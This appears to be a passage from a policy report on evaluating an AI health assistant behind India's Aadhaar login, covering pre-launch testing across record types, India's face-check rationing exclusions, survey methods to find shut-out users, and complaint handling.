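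Knowing the patient can matter a great deal in ordinary use, because the same advice can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their complete chat histories. The paper scored the safety of the health advice once in isolation and once against a profile built from the user's earlier conversations. The profiles came from ordinary chat accounts that weren't linked to a national ID. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked better models harder questions, so this doesn't prove that the models got worse, but an operator can't assume that an upgrade makes the advice safer.

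People who donate years of ChatGPT history have an account, a device and some confidence online, as do the users of Google's health app and the members of the paid online panel in the British experiment. Almost nothing in this literature covers people like a 67-year-old labourer whose login has failed.

### Running the same cases four ways

Comparing the advice that guests and logged-in users actually receive would mix the two causes together. The operator can separate them by running identical cases with different records. Meena's case would look like this:

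| What the assistant has | Meena's version | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Her pregnancy and normal blood pressure from earlier visits | Reassuring her because of old readings |
| Empty record | An account with nothing in it | Assuming that she is healthy and not pregnant |
| Wrong record | Her mother-in-law's age and enalapril prescription | Telling her to keep taking the tablets |
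| No login | Only what she types or says | Treating an ordinary headache, or asking her to log in first |

Meena needs to go to hospital today in all four versions, so any difference in the advice is a fault. In other cases, the advice should depend on the record. If a man with a penicillin allergy asks about an antibiotic, the assistant should warn him when it can see the allergy and ask about allergies when it can't. It would be unfair to mark the guest answer wrong because the assistant couldn't see the allergy, but the answer is wrong if the assistant doesn't ask.

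The assistant knows as little about a patient who logs in with an empty record as about one who doesn't log in. If the advice is worse with the empty record, the software is probably presenting blank fields to the model as facts, for example by turning an empty list into "no known allergies".

Each case needs an opening message and prepared answers that the patient gives only if the assistant asks. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend such scripts because a model scores worse on a single-message test when it asks sensible questions. The operator should run every case in each language, once as the patient would put it and once as a health worker would. The worker's version should include signs she could see and leave out anything Meena would hide from her. Some versions should include a relative who says nothing is wrong.

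With 100 cases, four kinds of record, three languages and two ways of asking, the test has 2,400 conversations. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so running each conversation five times brings the total to 12,000. Software can do the first scoring, but the two AI judges that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used disagreed on 11.5% of answers to patient-style messages, so doctors should read every case where the recommended action differs between versions, plus a random sample of the rest.

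The second stage needs real people, including some who failed the login during the operator's home visits. A researcher reads each of them a scenario in everyday words, and they consult the assistant in their own way. The study should measure what they would do next, not how much they liked the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between models in accuracy and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all of them favourably. A comparison group should seek advice wherever its members do now, such as from a chemist, a cousin or a web search.

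Testing through health workers needs care, because an ASHA who learns something from the assistant will use it with all her patients, including those meant to go without it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that dealt with a similar problem among 179 physicians. The researchers first randomly chose which physicians would have any patients with a chatbot, then which of those physicians' patients would get one. An operator can do the same with ASHAs and compare the patients of workers who never had the assistant with the patients of the other workers.

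### Which differences should block a launch

The operator should write down its limits before seeing any results, and apply them to each language separately. An overall harmful-advice rate of 4.8% could pass a 5% limit even if guests were getting harmful advice 12% of the time.

The strictest limit should apply to emergencies, because recognising danger signs rarely requires a record. A reasonable rule is to block the launch unless the test can rule out that the assistant's miss rate for emergencies is more than 2 percentage points higher for guests than for patients with a full record. If guests have 10,000 conversations a day and one in 200 is an emergency, a 2-point gap would mean one more missed emergency every day. The margin is a judgement, and an operator could defend a smaller one.

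A small test can't show whether the assistant misses emergencies equally often for guests and for patients with records. If it misses 8 out of 200 in each group, the true gap could still be nearly 4 points. Ruling out a 2-point gap takes about 1,500 emergency conversations per group if the miss rate is around 4%. Repeating a few cases many times provides much less evidence than testing different ones, so the operator needs a wide range of emergencies.

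For ordinary questions, the assistant can launch even if guests do somewhat worse than people who log in, provided it asks for the information it lacks. Guests should still do at least as well as people who use no assistant. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that advice from AI tools is "substantially better than nothing". He may well be right about current models, but the British control group had other sources of help, and it did at least as well as the people with chatbots. If guests in one language do worse than people who use no assistant, the assistant shouldn't launch in that language.

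Testing the advice with wrong records helps the operator work out how reliable its records must be. Suppose 3% of advice is harmful with the right record, 5% with an empty one and 25% with somebody else's. Compared with an empty record, the right one prevents 2 harmful answers in 100 and somebody else's adds 20. Using records therefore does more harm than good if more than about one in 11 belongs to the wrong person. If the operator can't show that its error rate is lower than this, it should launch without records and ask patients about their history instead.

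The rule should forbid an operator that fails the guest test from removing guest mode in order to pass. Removing it would lower the published error rate but leave everyone who depends on guest mode without advice. The operator should fix the advice and run the test again. It should also rerun the scripted cases every time it changes the model.

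## Finding the people who were shut out

Testing before launch lets an operator estimate who will fail the login. After launch, the operator has to find the people who did fail, many of whom will have given up. India's nutrition programme for mothers and small children has had this problem since it made a face check compulsory in July 2025. More than a year later, the ministry in charge still hadn't told parliament how many people had gone without food because of the check.

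### The face check for take-home rations

India has about 1.4 million village childcare centres, called anganwadis, which hand out packets of food for pregnant women, nursing mothers and children between six months and three years to eat at home. The women who run the centres record their work in a phone app called Poshan Tracker. According to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*, the Ministry of Women and Child Development piloted face checks in the app in August 2024, offered them nationwide that December and required them from 1 July 2025. The aim was to stop people from collecting food under false or duplicate names.

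A woman completes e-KYC, which the ministry says she needs to do only once. The worker enters the code that UIDAI texts to the woman's registered phone number and takes a live photograph of her, which software checks against her Aadhaar record. After that, the app matches her face each time she collects a ration, according to 5 Dariya News. A parent or guardian takes the face check in place of a young child.

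*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes Renu, a 26-year-old mother of two in Jharkhand. Her Aadhaar photograph shows her at 18, and the phone that receives her codes is with her husband, who works on a building site in Delhi. Her rations stopped ten weeks after she gave birth. When she goes to the centre, staff tell her that her name is no longer on the list.

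Preeti, who lives in Bihar, was nine months pregnant and anaemic when Rizwan met her, and had received no rations for four months. She had twice travelled four kilometres to the block office to update her photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down. A new photograph might not have helped for long, because she expected her face to change again after the birth.

Workers do what they can to get a match. Neelam, who runs a centre in Bihar, asks women to take off their headscarves, wipe away sweat and stand in better light. The checks take her more than four hours a day in the weeks she has to do them. Her centre has still lost three pregnant women and five nursing mothers as beneficiaries.

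The investigation also started a dispute about the software. Anoop, a researcher at Aalto University, examined the app's installation file and found ML Kit, a free Google toolkit for detecting faces in pictures. Rizwan concluded in the article that a Google algorithm was deciding who got food. Google replied that ML Kit can't recognise individuals and that developers are responsible for how they use it.

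Google is right that detecting a face is a different task from identifying whose face it is. The second part of the investigation, Pulitzer Center's *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026), explains more precisely that ML Kit detects the face and another system, which the government hasn't disclosed, matches it. Google's role therefore matters less than the fact that the matching system has no published error rate and there is no sign that the ministry tested it on pregnant women.

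Workers also use Poshan Tracker to open ABHA health accounts, so a woman who drops off its list may lose her easiest way to get the account that an AI health assistant would require.

### The ministry's account

The ministry says several features protect women who have trouble with the check. Workers can match faces offline and upload the data within five days. Since the text message code is needed only once, later network failures shouldn't stop anyone from collecting food. A woman who can't come to the centre can nominate someone to collect for her, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026).

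These features mostly help women who have already completed the first check. Renu had trouble with that one-time code, and the nominee option is for registered women. A February 2026 change comes closer to solving her problem by letting workers register pregnant and nursing women with a voter card, passport, bank passbook or ration card. A supervisor has to approve the document, and Rizwan reports that face recognition is still required.

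The ministry also told parliament that centres could still hand out rations without a face match, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 89 Per Cent Take-Home Ration Beneficiary Verification Under FRS*. But one supervisor's message, quoted by Rizwan, told workers to stop giving food to children aged three to six without a match, and said that from the next month the centre's supplies would depend on how many people had passed. Ration dealers in Jharkhand had faced a similar rule, and families there received less when deliveries were cut.

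When an MP asked whether people without phones could still get the full range of services, the Ministry of Women and Child Development answered that there were "no entry barriers" (*Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme*, 2025). *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens* (Della Lena and Crispino) describes barriers in a remote district where many people have no phone or no Aadhaar number. Some eligible women there stop coming because the procedure is complicated and often fails. This account rests on interviews with seven workers and helpers, so it can't show how common the problem is. But a record of failed scans would miss these women, because they no longer come.

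### What the official figures count

The August, November and June figures below come from the ministry's replies to parliament. The December figures come from the ministry's annual review, which World Trade Scanner's *Year End Review 2025* reprints.

| Date | People eligible | Completed e-KYC and face match | Official rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 49.1 million | 36.9 million | 75.12% |
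| 30 November 2025 | 47.7 million | 44.4 million | 93.18% |
| 31 December 2025 | 47.3 million | 45.1 million | 91.38% |
| June 2026 | 43.7 million | 42.8 million | 97.87% |

The December percentages don't match the totals beside them, since 45.1 million out of 47.3 million is 95%. According to the review, 27.9 million people, or 52.68%, had also received rations through face matching, but 27.9 million out of 47.3 million is 59%. Madhukalya's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* gave the same totals and percentages on 8 January 2026, citing ministry sources. The ministry repeated them in its own release the next day, so newspapers did not introduce the errors.

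The 91.38% figure implies a total of 49.4 million people and the 52.68% figure implies 53 million, so the ministry may have used totals from two different lists. The 95% figure is more believable than the 91.38% because it fits the steady rise from November to June.

The ministry reported that 27.9 million people received rations through face matching during December. In the press, Rizwan mistook this one-month figure for a running total and wrote that nearly half of those eligible had been "locked out".

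The totals don't support that conclusion. In December, 19.4 million eligible people did not receive food through face matching. But 45.1 million people had already completed the first check, so at least 17.2 million of the 19.4 million had passed it. Some of them may have failed the monthly match, while others may have received food without a scan or not come that month. Rizwan found that many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months, though women still had to come for face scans to stay on the list.

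In June 2026, 932,322 eligible people had not completed the check. Some of them may have received food another way, so this is not a count of people denied food. The other 42.8 million may not all have received food either. Two MPs had asked how many people went without rations or received them late, and one of them, Mansoor Ali Khan, said he would ask again.

The government does publish one count of people fed. PIB's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that over 55 million of the 89.3 million people registered received supplementary nutrition on at least 15 days in May 2026. That count can't show how many people were shut out, because it covers the whole nutrition programme, including cooked meals for older children. Kesharwani's *Anganwadis* reported that coverage of supplementary nutrition in Madhya Pradesh had fallen even though Aadhaar verification had reached 99.93%. An operator could likewise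 report a 98% login rate while many users get no useful answer.

### How removing people raises the success rate

The number of eligible people in the table fell by 5.4 million, or 11%, between August 2025 and June 2026. If it had stayed at 49.1 million, the 42.8 million people matched in June would have been 87% of those eligible, not 98%. The smaller total accounts for nearly half of the rise in the match rate. The number of people matched also fell by 2.3 million between December and June, while the rate went up.

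Some of the decline could be innocent, since children grow too old for take-home rations, mothers stop breastfeeding, and the ministry set out to remove duplicates. The June total also covers only "active" beneficiaries, which may be a narrower definition than before. But several workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to remove people who repeatedly failed the face match, at least three or four women per centre, and to add women who could pass.

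Suppose a centre has 40 women on its list, and 34 of them pass.

| | On the list | Passed | Reported rate | Share of the original 40 who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 34 | 85% | 85% |
| After the worker removes four who failed | 36 | 34 | 94% | 85% |
| After she adds four new women who pass | 40 | 38 | 95% | 85% |

The supervisor sees a ten-point improvement, though none of the six women who failed has received anything. The list's total is also back at 40, so an auditor who compared only totals would find nothing wrong.

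Figures from Jammu and Kashmir seem to clear the ministry of shutting people out. Between November and June, the match rate rose from 89% to 98% while the eligible total hardly changed, from 438,722 to 438,600, according to Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir*. Most likely, workers got more people through the check. But removing people who hadn't matched and adding others who had would give the same result, and only a list of who left and why could rule that out.

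Rizwan's evidence comes from interviews with more than 15 workers in three states and from supervisors' messages, so it doesn't show how often this happened. But the workers had a reason to do it. In June 2025, Uttar Pradesh's government ordered 100% coverage by 1 July, less than two weeks away, according to The Week's *OTP face recognition for take-home ration to be rolled out across UP* (2025). Supervisors warned workers they would have to explain incomplete dashboards. Workers were already worried about missed rations and pressure from officials before the check became compulsory (Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*).

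This also makes state rates hard to interpret. In June, Karnataka reported 99.94%, Kerala 90.91% and Arunachal Pradesh 74.99%. Kerala may have had more trouble with the check than Karnataka, or it may have kept more people on its list after they failed.

An AI health assistant can produce the same distortion without anyone deleting a name. Software companies usually report on "active users", which leaves out people who can't log in. The operator should instead fix a list on a given day, such as everyone in a district who had registered or tried to register by 1 January. A year later, it should place each person in one of three groups: served, gone for a confirmed reason such as death or moving away, or unaccounted for. A failed login doesn't count as a confirmed reason.

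### The households behind cancelled ration cards

The best way to find out whether the deleted names belonged to real people is to visit them. The Wire reported that between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand cancelled about 6% of the ration cards in ten districts that Muralidharan and colleagues studied. The state called the holders "ghosts". In a sample of 3,901 cards, the state had cancelled 213, of which 26 were fake and 187 (about 88%) belonged to real households. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 83% and 92%.

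Cards without a linked Aadhaar number were more likely to be cancelled. Jean Drèze disputes the study's interpretation of the short-lived reconciliation of grain deliveries, but he told The Wire that its evidence of real households losing their cards matched what he and others had seen.

The 88% figure can't be extended to the whole country. States cancelled 24.9 million cards between 2020 and 2025, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*, citing reasons that included duplicates, ineligible holders and e-KYC mismatches. The government described all 4.14 million cards deleted in 2025 as ineligible, ETV Bharat (2026) reported. Some surely were, but Jharkhand had also been confident that it was deleting ghost cards, so household visits are needed to check the government's description.

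The risk continues. Punjabi Jagran reported that in August 2026 Jharkhand was preparing to remove about 163,000 people from its ration rolls, 26% of those the central government had flagged, including some who had drawn no ration for six months.

An operator can copy the Jharkhand method cheaply. Every three months, it can pick 200 accounts at random from those it closed, rejected or marked as dormant, and send someone to find the people behind them. The visitor should ask them whether they still want health advice and what happened when they last tried to log in.

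### Logging the logins that people abandon

UIDAI's records are a poor place to look for people who were shut out. In its 2021 audit, CAG found that UIDAI had no system for analysing what caused authentication errors, and recommended that it study the failures, which UIDAI agreed to do. But even a thorough analysis would miss anyone who gave up before making an authentication request.

The operator's own software can record the people who were shut out if it starts logging when someone opens the app. In this invented example, 1,000 people open the app in one week, and these are the ones who leave without an answer.

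| Where they stopped | People | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before typing an Aadhaar number | 40 | Unwilling to give it, or don't have it to hand |
| After asking for a code, without entering one | 30 | Old SIM, or a phone that is with a husband |
| After entering a wrong or expired code | 10 | Slow delivery, or difficulty reading |
| At the face check | 20 | Old photograph, or poor light |
| After logging in | 15 | Lost signal, or couldn't find where to ask |

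In total, 115 people (11.5%) got no answer. UIDAI would have a record of at most 30 failed checks, from wrong codes and rejected faces, so its figure would be about 3%. The operator would also learn that the biggest loss came before any check, so a better matching algorithm couldn't fix it.

The software can record the step at which someone leaves, but often not the reason. When someone is about to leave, the app can ask "What went wrong?" and offer a few answers that it also reads aloud, such as "The code went to another phone" or "I don't want to give my number". Most people won't reply, but the replies will help explain why others left.

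The operator should count people rather than login attempts, because people who can log in make most of the attempts. Suppose 960 of 1,000 people can log in, and each does so 20 times a month. The other 40 try twice and give up. That makes 19,200 successes and 80 failures, so 99.6% of attempts succeed while 4% of the people are shut out. If the 960 logged in more often, the success rate would rise even though the same 40 people were still shut out.

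Counting people who haven't identified themselves is harder. The app can give each phone a random number, but it will count people who share a phone as one person and count someone who tries two phones twice. Shared phones are common in the households the operator is most concerned about, so the count will probably be too low.

The log also creates a privacy risk. A record that a woman asked about HIV and then left at the Aadhaar screen could harm her if her husband or an official found it. The log should hold the step the person reached, the time, the type of phone and the district, but never the question. The operator should delete the phone's random number after a few months.

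### Surveying people who are not in the logs

Someone who hears from a neighbour that the assistant requires Aadhaar may never open it, so the operator has to look for her on a list that doesn't come from the login records. Such lists are getting scarcer. Households whose ration cards the state cancelled are no longer on the current ration list, and Renu is no longer on the Poshan Tracker list.

Paper records can be better than an app for finding people who were shut out. Shyamla Devi, who runs a centre in Jharkhand, has 30 children enrolled in the app but feeds 42, according to Pulitzer Center. She had to remove the other 12 from the app. A visitor would find the problem in one morning by comparing the number of children at breakfast with the number in the app. Workers like her still keep paper registers because they don't trust the app, but the ministry has advised states to stop using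 the registers. An operator should ask clinics and health workers to keep their paper records.

If there is no good list, interviewers can make one by choosing villages at random and writing down every household in them. This takes longer, but it includes people who have no document of any kind.

The number of people to interview depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a simple random sample, it is

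*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a rate of about 2% measured to within half a percentage point, *p* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.005, so *n* is about 3,000. The operator would expect a sample of that size to include around 60 people who were shut out.

A real survey needs to be larger for two reasons. Interviewers usually visit about 20 people per village, and people in one village share a phone mast and a health worker, so their answers tend to be alike. If the correlation between neighbours' answers is a modest 0.05, the survey needs nearly twice as many people, about 5,900. A general sample also contains too few people from small groups. Among 3,000 adults there may be only about 50 pregnant women, so a single failure would change their rate by two points. The operator needs a separate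 sample for each group it worries about, though it can accept a wider margin of error. About 860 people are enough to measure a 10% rate to within two points.

Interviewers should ask people what happened to them, in the order it happened. They can ask when the person last wanted health advice, where they went, whether they tried the assistant, what appeared on the screen and what they did next. Many people who had been shut out would not understand the question "Did authentication fail?" Interviewers should return when someone is away, because migrant workers who are never at home are also more likely to have an outdated phone number.

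### Phone surveys and test callers

Household surveys are slow, so an operator might run one a year and use phone surveys in between. In 2018, when the southern state of Telangana made cash payments to farmers, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, with Jeffrey Weaver, tested phone monitoring of the officials responsible. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned that someone would phone farmers to ask whether they had been paid. The number of farmers who never got paid fell by about 8%, at a cost of less than four cents for each extra dollar delivered.

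The effect came from officials knowing that somebody would ask the farmers. Calling patients could have the same effect on clinic staff who are supposed to help them past a failed login. The calls would do less about software faults, which nobody at the clinic can fix, but they would still reveal them.

A phone survey will miss most people who failed because they had no working phone or number on file, so it will underestimate the exclusion rate. A call can also expose a woman if her husband answers and hears that she "didn't finish her question". The caller should say only that the health service is asking people how well it works, and ask to speak to a woman of the household if a woman's phone failed.

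Test callers check whether the fallbacks exist in practice. The operator hires people who have an old SIM, a worn fingerprint or an outdated photograph to use the service under their own identity. They record whether the guest button was easy to find, whether a clinic worker offered another way in and how long it took. The supervisor's message about rations shows why this is necessary, since the ministry was telling parliament that people could get food without a face match. If staff at 30 of 50 clinics offer the fallback, the true share of clinics offering it is probably between 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

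The testers shouldn't pretend to have an emergency on a line staffed by people, because they would delay real patients. They will also do better than ordinary users because they know a fallback is supposed to exist. Preeti and the other women Rizwan interviewed had never heard of the programme's helpline.

Each method misses someone, so the operator should compare them.

| Method | How often | People it is likely to miss |
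|---|---|---|
| Login records | Continuously | Anyone who never opened the app |
| Phone survey | Monthly | People without a phone or with a new number |
| Visits to closed accounts | Every three months | People who never had an account |
| Test callers | Every three months | People who don't know that a fallback exists |
| Household survey | Yearly | People who are away from home |

If the records show that 3% of people got no answer and the household survey finds 9%, the survey is probably more accurate.

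### When to stop requiring the login

The operator should decide before launch which figures will suspend the login requirement, and publish them, because measurement protects people only if a bad figure leads to a change. Indian welfare policy supports this. In PIB's *UIDAI enabling multi modal authentication facilitating periodic updation and strengthening infrastructure* (2026), a minister told parliament that the Aadhaar Act forbids denying benefits to eligible people because authentication failed. In 2018 and 2021, the Bombay High Court ordered food distribution regardless of Aadhaar problems, according to Pulitzer Center. Neither the minister's statement nor the reported orders specify how many failures are too many or who has to act.

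The limits in this table are judgements that an operator could reasonably tighten.

| Figure | Group | Limit | Who suspends the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases where a login delayed a warning about danger signs | Everyone | One case | The duty manager, for the whole service, the same day |
| People who tried and got no answer by any route within an hour | Each at-risk group in each district, every week | 2% | The software, automatically |
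| Gap between the household survey and the login records | Each at-risk group, every year | 1 percentage point | An outside monitor |
| People who left the list without a confirmed reason | Each district, every month | 1% | An outside monitor |
| A figure that the operator can't supply | The group concerned | One missed report | An outside monitor |

The last row addresses a problem in the nutrition programme, where nobody could act on the number of people denied food because the ministry didn't provide it. Suspending the ID requirement whenever that number is missing gives the operator a reason to collect it.

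While the requirement is suspended, logging in would be optional. Anyone could get general advice, and a PIN or another document would be enough to open medical records. If the software can't identify who is in the affected group, it should suspend the requirement for the whole district.

Weekly checks will cause some false alarms. If 500 people in a group try to use the assistant each week, the 2% limit allows ten failures. A group with a true failure rate of 1% will exceed that limit by chance in slightly more than 1% of weeks, which across 20 such groups makes about 14 unnecessary suspensions a year. A group with a true rate of 4% will exceed it in the first week 99% of the time. An operator could avoid false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but the smallest groups would wait longest. An unnecessary suspension does little damage, because everyone who can log in may continue to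 do so.

The people who make decisions about the ID requirement must not be judged on login numbers. Anganwadi supervisors had to show a full dashboard, and workers say this is why they removed women who failed the identity check. A state health official with no stake in the assistant could be the outside monitor, with a women's organisation or a university running the surveys. Health workers should also be able to suspend the ID requirement in their own village for a day, such as during an outage, without asking anyone.

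Restoring the requirement should be harder than suspending it. The operator should have to show what it fixed, and a new survey should find the group's rate below the limit. That survey must count everyone who was on the list before the suspension, including those no longer on it.

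## Handling complaints and putting errors right

Surveys can find people who would never complain, but some patients the service has failed will contact the operator directly. The operator then needs someone who can fix the problem quickly. India has dealt with complaints about Aadhaar for years, and its national auditor has studied how UIDAI handled them.

### What the auditor found at UIDAI

UIDAI's contact centre registered about 7.1 million new complaints in 2018-19, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. Most were about updates to Aadhaar records. Another 446,269 were about authentication, nine times as many as the year before.

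These totals left out complaints that people made directly to UIDAI's regional offices, because the central system didn't record them. The auditor called their number "significantly high". If a regional office didn't resolve a complaint, the complaint wasn't passed to the next level, so the person had to file a new one. UIDAI therefore couldn't trace how long anyone had been trying to get a problem fixed, or judge how well its complaint system worked.

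Even the central figures look doubtful. Up to 2017-18, each year's totals account exactly for the next year's opening backlog. For 2018-19, UIDAI reported resolving exactly as many complaints as it received in each of three categories. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and would mean the 14,555 complaints left over from the previous year were still waiting. UIDAI may have entered the number received as the number resolved.

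| Date | Complaints waiting | Over 30 days | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 58,697 | 6,326 | 960 |
| 14 September 2020 | 27,654 | 2,609 | 442 |
| 31 March 2021 | 48,000 | 7,020 | 496 |

UIDAI offered the September figures as evidence of progress, and said cases involving corruption or fraud needed more time. Six months later the backlog had grown by three-quarters, and more people had been waiting over a month than at the start. The auditor also counted 26,247 technical support complaints more than a month old. The table shows only 6,326, though it should include complaints of every kind, so the two counts probably come from different lists.

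UIDAI told the auditor that it was building a single central system. UIDAI (2022) announced in November that it was resolving nearly 92% of complaints within a week. It reported in a further release that by December its headquarters and regional offices were using the same software to record and track complaints. That should fix the missing records. But at the 2018-19 volume, more than 550,000 complaints a year would still take longer than a week to resolve.

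Parliament's accounts committee took up the audit in July 2025 and raised concerns about biometric mismatches that caused people to lose their benefits, as Joy reported in *Parliament panel urges UIDAI to review data security breach*. Two cases from 2026 show that some people still wait a long time. Both reached the Central Information Commission, which hears disputes about requests under India's freedom of information law.

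Silak Ram Verma, a 79-year-old man in Delhi, asked UIDAI three times between August and November 2024 to update his photograph and mobile number, two details a health login would also depend on. He received reference numbers but no explanation, so in February 2025 he filed an information request. UIDAI answered that such requests were not a way to complain. It said it had completed one update, was still processing another and had rejected the third because of a "biometric issue". The Central Information Commission closed the matter in *Silak Ram Verma vs Ministry Of Electronics & Information Technology* (2026), two years after his first attempt. The Commission could decide only whether UIDAI had deliberately withheld information, not whether UIDAI should fix his record.

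Amit Kumar, from Bihar, asked what had happened to a complaint about suspected fraud. UIDAI first sent a one-sentence reply that it was taking action under the Aadhaar Act. Two days before the hearing it gave a fuller reply, which the Central Information Commission's *Amit Kumar vs Unique Identification Authority of India* (2026) quotes. UIDAI wrote "Time period is not defined" when asked how long the complaint should take, and named nobody when asked which officer had it. The complaint had been open for more than six months. A patient in Kumar's position would not know whom to call. However, a fraud investigation takes longer than repairing a login, and two cases can't show how common such delays are.

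### Other places to complain

UIDAI's helpline, 1947, works in 12 languages. Staff answer until 11 pm from Monday to Saturday and until 5 pm on Sundays, according to UIDAI's *Grievances Redressal*. Outside those hours, callers can use only an automated menu. The nutrition programme's helpline, 1515, offers 17 languages but closes at 6 pm, South First reported.

The National e-Governance Division, a government technology body, runs the nutrition helpline. Pulitzer Center found that the division doesn't separate mothers' complaints from those of the workers who use the app, so nobody can tell how many mothers called because they got no food. Workers can also report faults inside the app, but most of those interviewed didn't know this. A health assistant that both patients and ASHAs use should record who is complaining and on whose behalf.

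The complaint system of PM-JAY, the public hospital insurance scheme, comes closest to what a health assistant needs. The *Grievance Redressal Guidelines* (2021), issued under the National Health Authority's earlier name, the National Health Agency, set up several levels of complaint handling. A reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, describes a named officer and a committee at district, state and national level. Calls about refused treatment get the highest priority. The helpline, 14555, is open day and night, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare.

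*Zero tolerance for fraud in Ayushman scheme* (Saha, 2024) reports that the scheme's central portal had registered 18,184 complaints by December 2024. Gujarat counted 15,130 in three years and said it had dealt with 14,205 of them, according to another Rajya Sabha (2024) reply, though that doesn't mean the patients got their treatment. Gujarat's count includes calls, emails and letters, and covers a scheme merged with the state's own, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, one state came close to the national portal's total, which suggests that the portal misses many complaints.

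Members can now also complain through Ayushman Sarathi, the WhatsApp chatbot. The official statement that Prokerala quoted promises "timely grievance registration". The phrase refers to how quickly a member can file a complaint and sets no limit on how long she waits for an answer.

Anyone can also complain through CPGRAMS, the central government's general complaints portal. The Press Information Bureau says people without internet access can file through more than 500,000 Common Service Centres, which are local internet shops staffed by an operator. The portal received 1.52 million complaints between January and mid-July 2026. Central ministries closed them in 13 days on average, against a limit of 21 days, ThePrint reported. In 2014 the average was 157 days.

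An average can hide very long waits. If a ministry closes 95 complaints in two days each and takes 222 days to close each of the other five, its average is also 13 days. The government's scoring system for ministries, which the Press Information Bureau published, uses more than the average. But about 15% of the score depends on how few people appeal, so a ministry scores higher if dissatisfied people give up instead of appealing.

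None of these channels exists to review medical advice from software. A health assistant's operator will have to build that itself.

### Who answers for what

| Organisation | What it can put right | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| UIDAI | The phone number, photograph or fingerprints on the Aadhaar record | Why the patient was logging in, or what happened to her afterwards |
| National Health Authority | Faults in the health account and the network that links records | The assistant's answers |
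| The assistant's operator | Access, the choice of profile, and advice it has already given | Mistakes in a hospital's own files |
| The model's maker | Faults in how the model reasons or answers | Whether the record belonged to the patient |
| The clinic or laboratory | A wrong entry in the original record | How others have used their copies |

The government calls Aadhaar a "purpose-agnostic identity platform", according to PIB. UIDAI doesn't collect the purpose of a check, and it is jointly responsible for complaints about failed checks with the ministry that runs the scheme. UIDAI's chief executive went further in 2017, saying the rules made the agency that demanded Aadhaar responsible for enrolling people and for serving them until they were enrolled (The Hindu, *Aadhaar not liable for denial of benefits, says UIDAI chief*).

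An HIV patient is safer if UIDAI doesn't know which clinic she is logging in to. But without that information, UIDAI can't tell a woman with chest pain from a man buying a SIM card, so it can't decide whose complaint is urgent. The assistant's operator can, and it also chose to require the login, so it should take every complaint about the assistant, whoever caused the fault.

Each organisation involved can treat errors as another's responsibility. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* notes that UIDAI disclaims responsibility for linking errors, while the departments that keep the lists depend on the links. In 2018, an MP asked how many people had complained of losing benefits. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied in *Authentication Failures for Aadhaar Identity Verification* (2018) that the ministries running the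 schemes would have the details. In 2026, MPs asked one of those ministries about nutrition, and it didn't give a number either.

Another MP asked whether the government would compensate people for rations, pensions or wages they had lost through Aadhaar failures. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology answered that no resident could be denied benefits because authentication had failed. That was the rule, but the MP had asked about people who lost benefits despite it. Officials who assume the rule is always followed have no reason to count these people or compensate them.

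### Following Meena's complaint

Suppose Meena's code went to her old SIM card, and the assistant on her husband's phone gave her the enalapril advice meant for her mother-in-law. A doctor has now stopped the tablets, and her husband complains.

He begins with UIDAI, since the trouble started with the code. UIDAI finds that the code went to the number on Meena's record, which it says only she, as the holder, can change. The National Health Authority finds that she has no account. The hospital confirms that her mother-in-law's prescription is correct.

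The model's maker reads the conversation and finds that the model gave reasonable advice for the patient described to it, a 61-year-old woman with high blood pressure. The maker can also say that the app's developer is responsible for how the app uses the model. Google took this position about its face-detection toolkit in the nutrition app, Rizwan reported.

All these answers are accurate, but they don't resolve Meena's complaint. The login requirement led her to use somebody else's phone, and the app then opened a profile without checking who was using it. The operator could see this only if it kept the records of the failed registration, the profile selection and the conversation together. If its support staff treat the complaint as a login problem and send the husband to UIDAI, nobody will examine the advice.

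### Why few complaints do not mean few errors

To complain about being shut out, a person must realise that the refusal was a mistake, know where to complain, and be able and willing to do so. As a made-up example, suppose the login wrongly shuts out 1,000 people. If 600 of them realise it was a mistake, 180 of those know where to complain, 90 of those are able to and 45 of those are willing, the operator receives 45 complaints.

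Bad advice produces even fewer complaints than login failures, because a patient whose headache gets worse will usually blame the illness. If only 100 of 1,000 people given harmful advice find out it was harmful, and the other shares stay the same, the operator receives seven or eight complaints. It would then see six times as many complaints about the login as about the advice, though both had failed the same number of people.

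Preeti, who went without rations while pregnant in Bihar, did not complain because she didn't know where to go. Others can't meet the requirements for filing a complaint. UIDAI asks people to have an enrolment or request number ready, which someone who never managed to enrol won't have. CPGRAMS asks users to register first. UIDAI's chatbot, Aadhaar Mitra, works only in English and Hindi. A health assistant with its complaint form behind the login would receive the fewest complaints from the people who most needed to make them.

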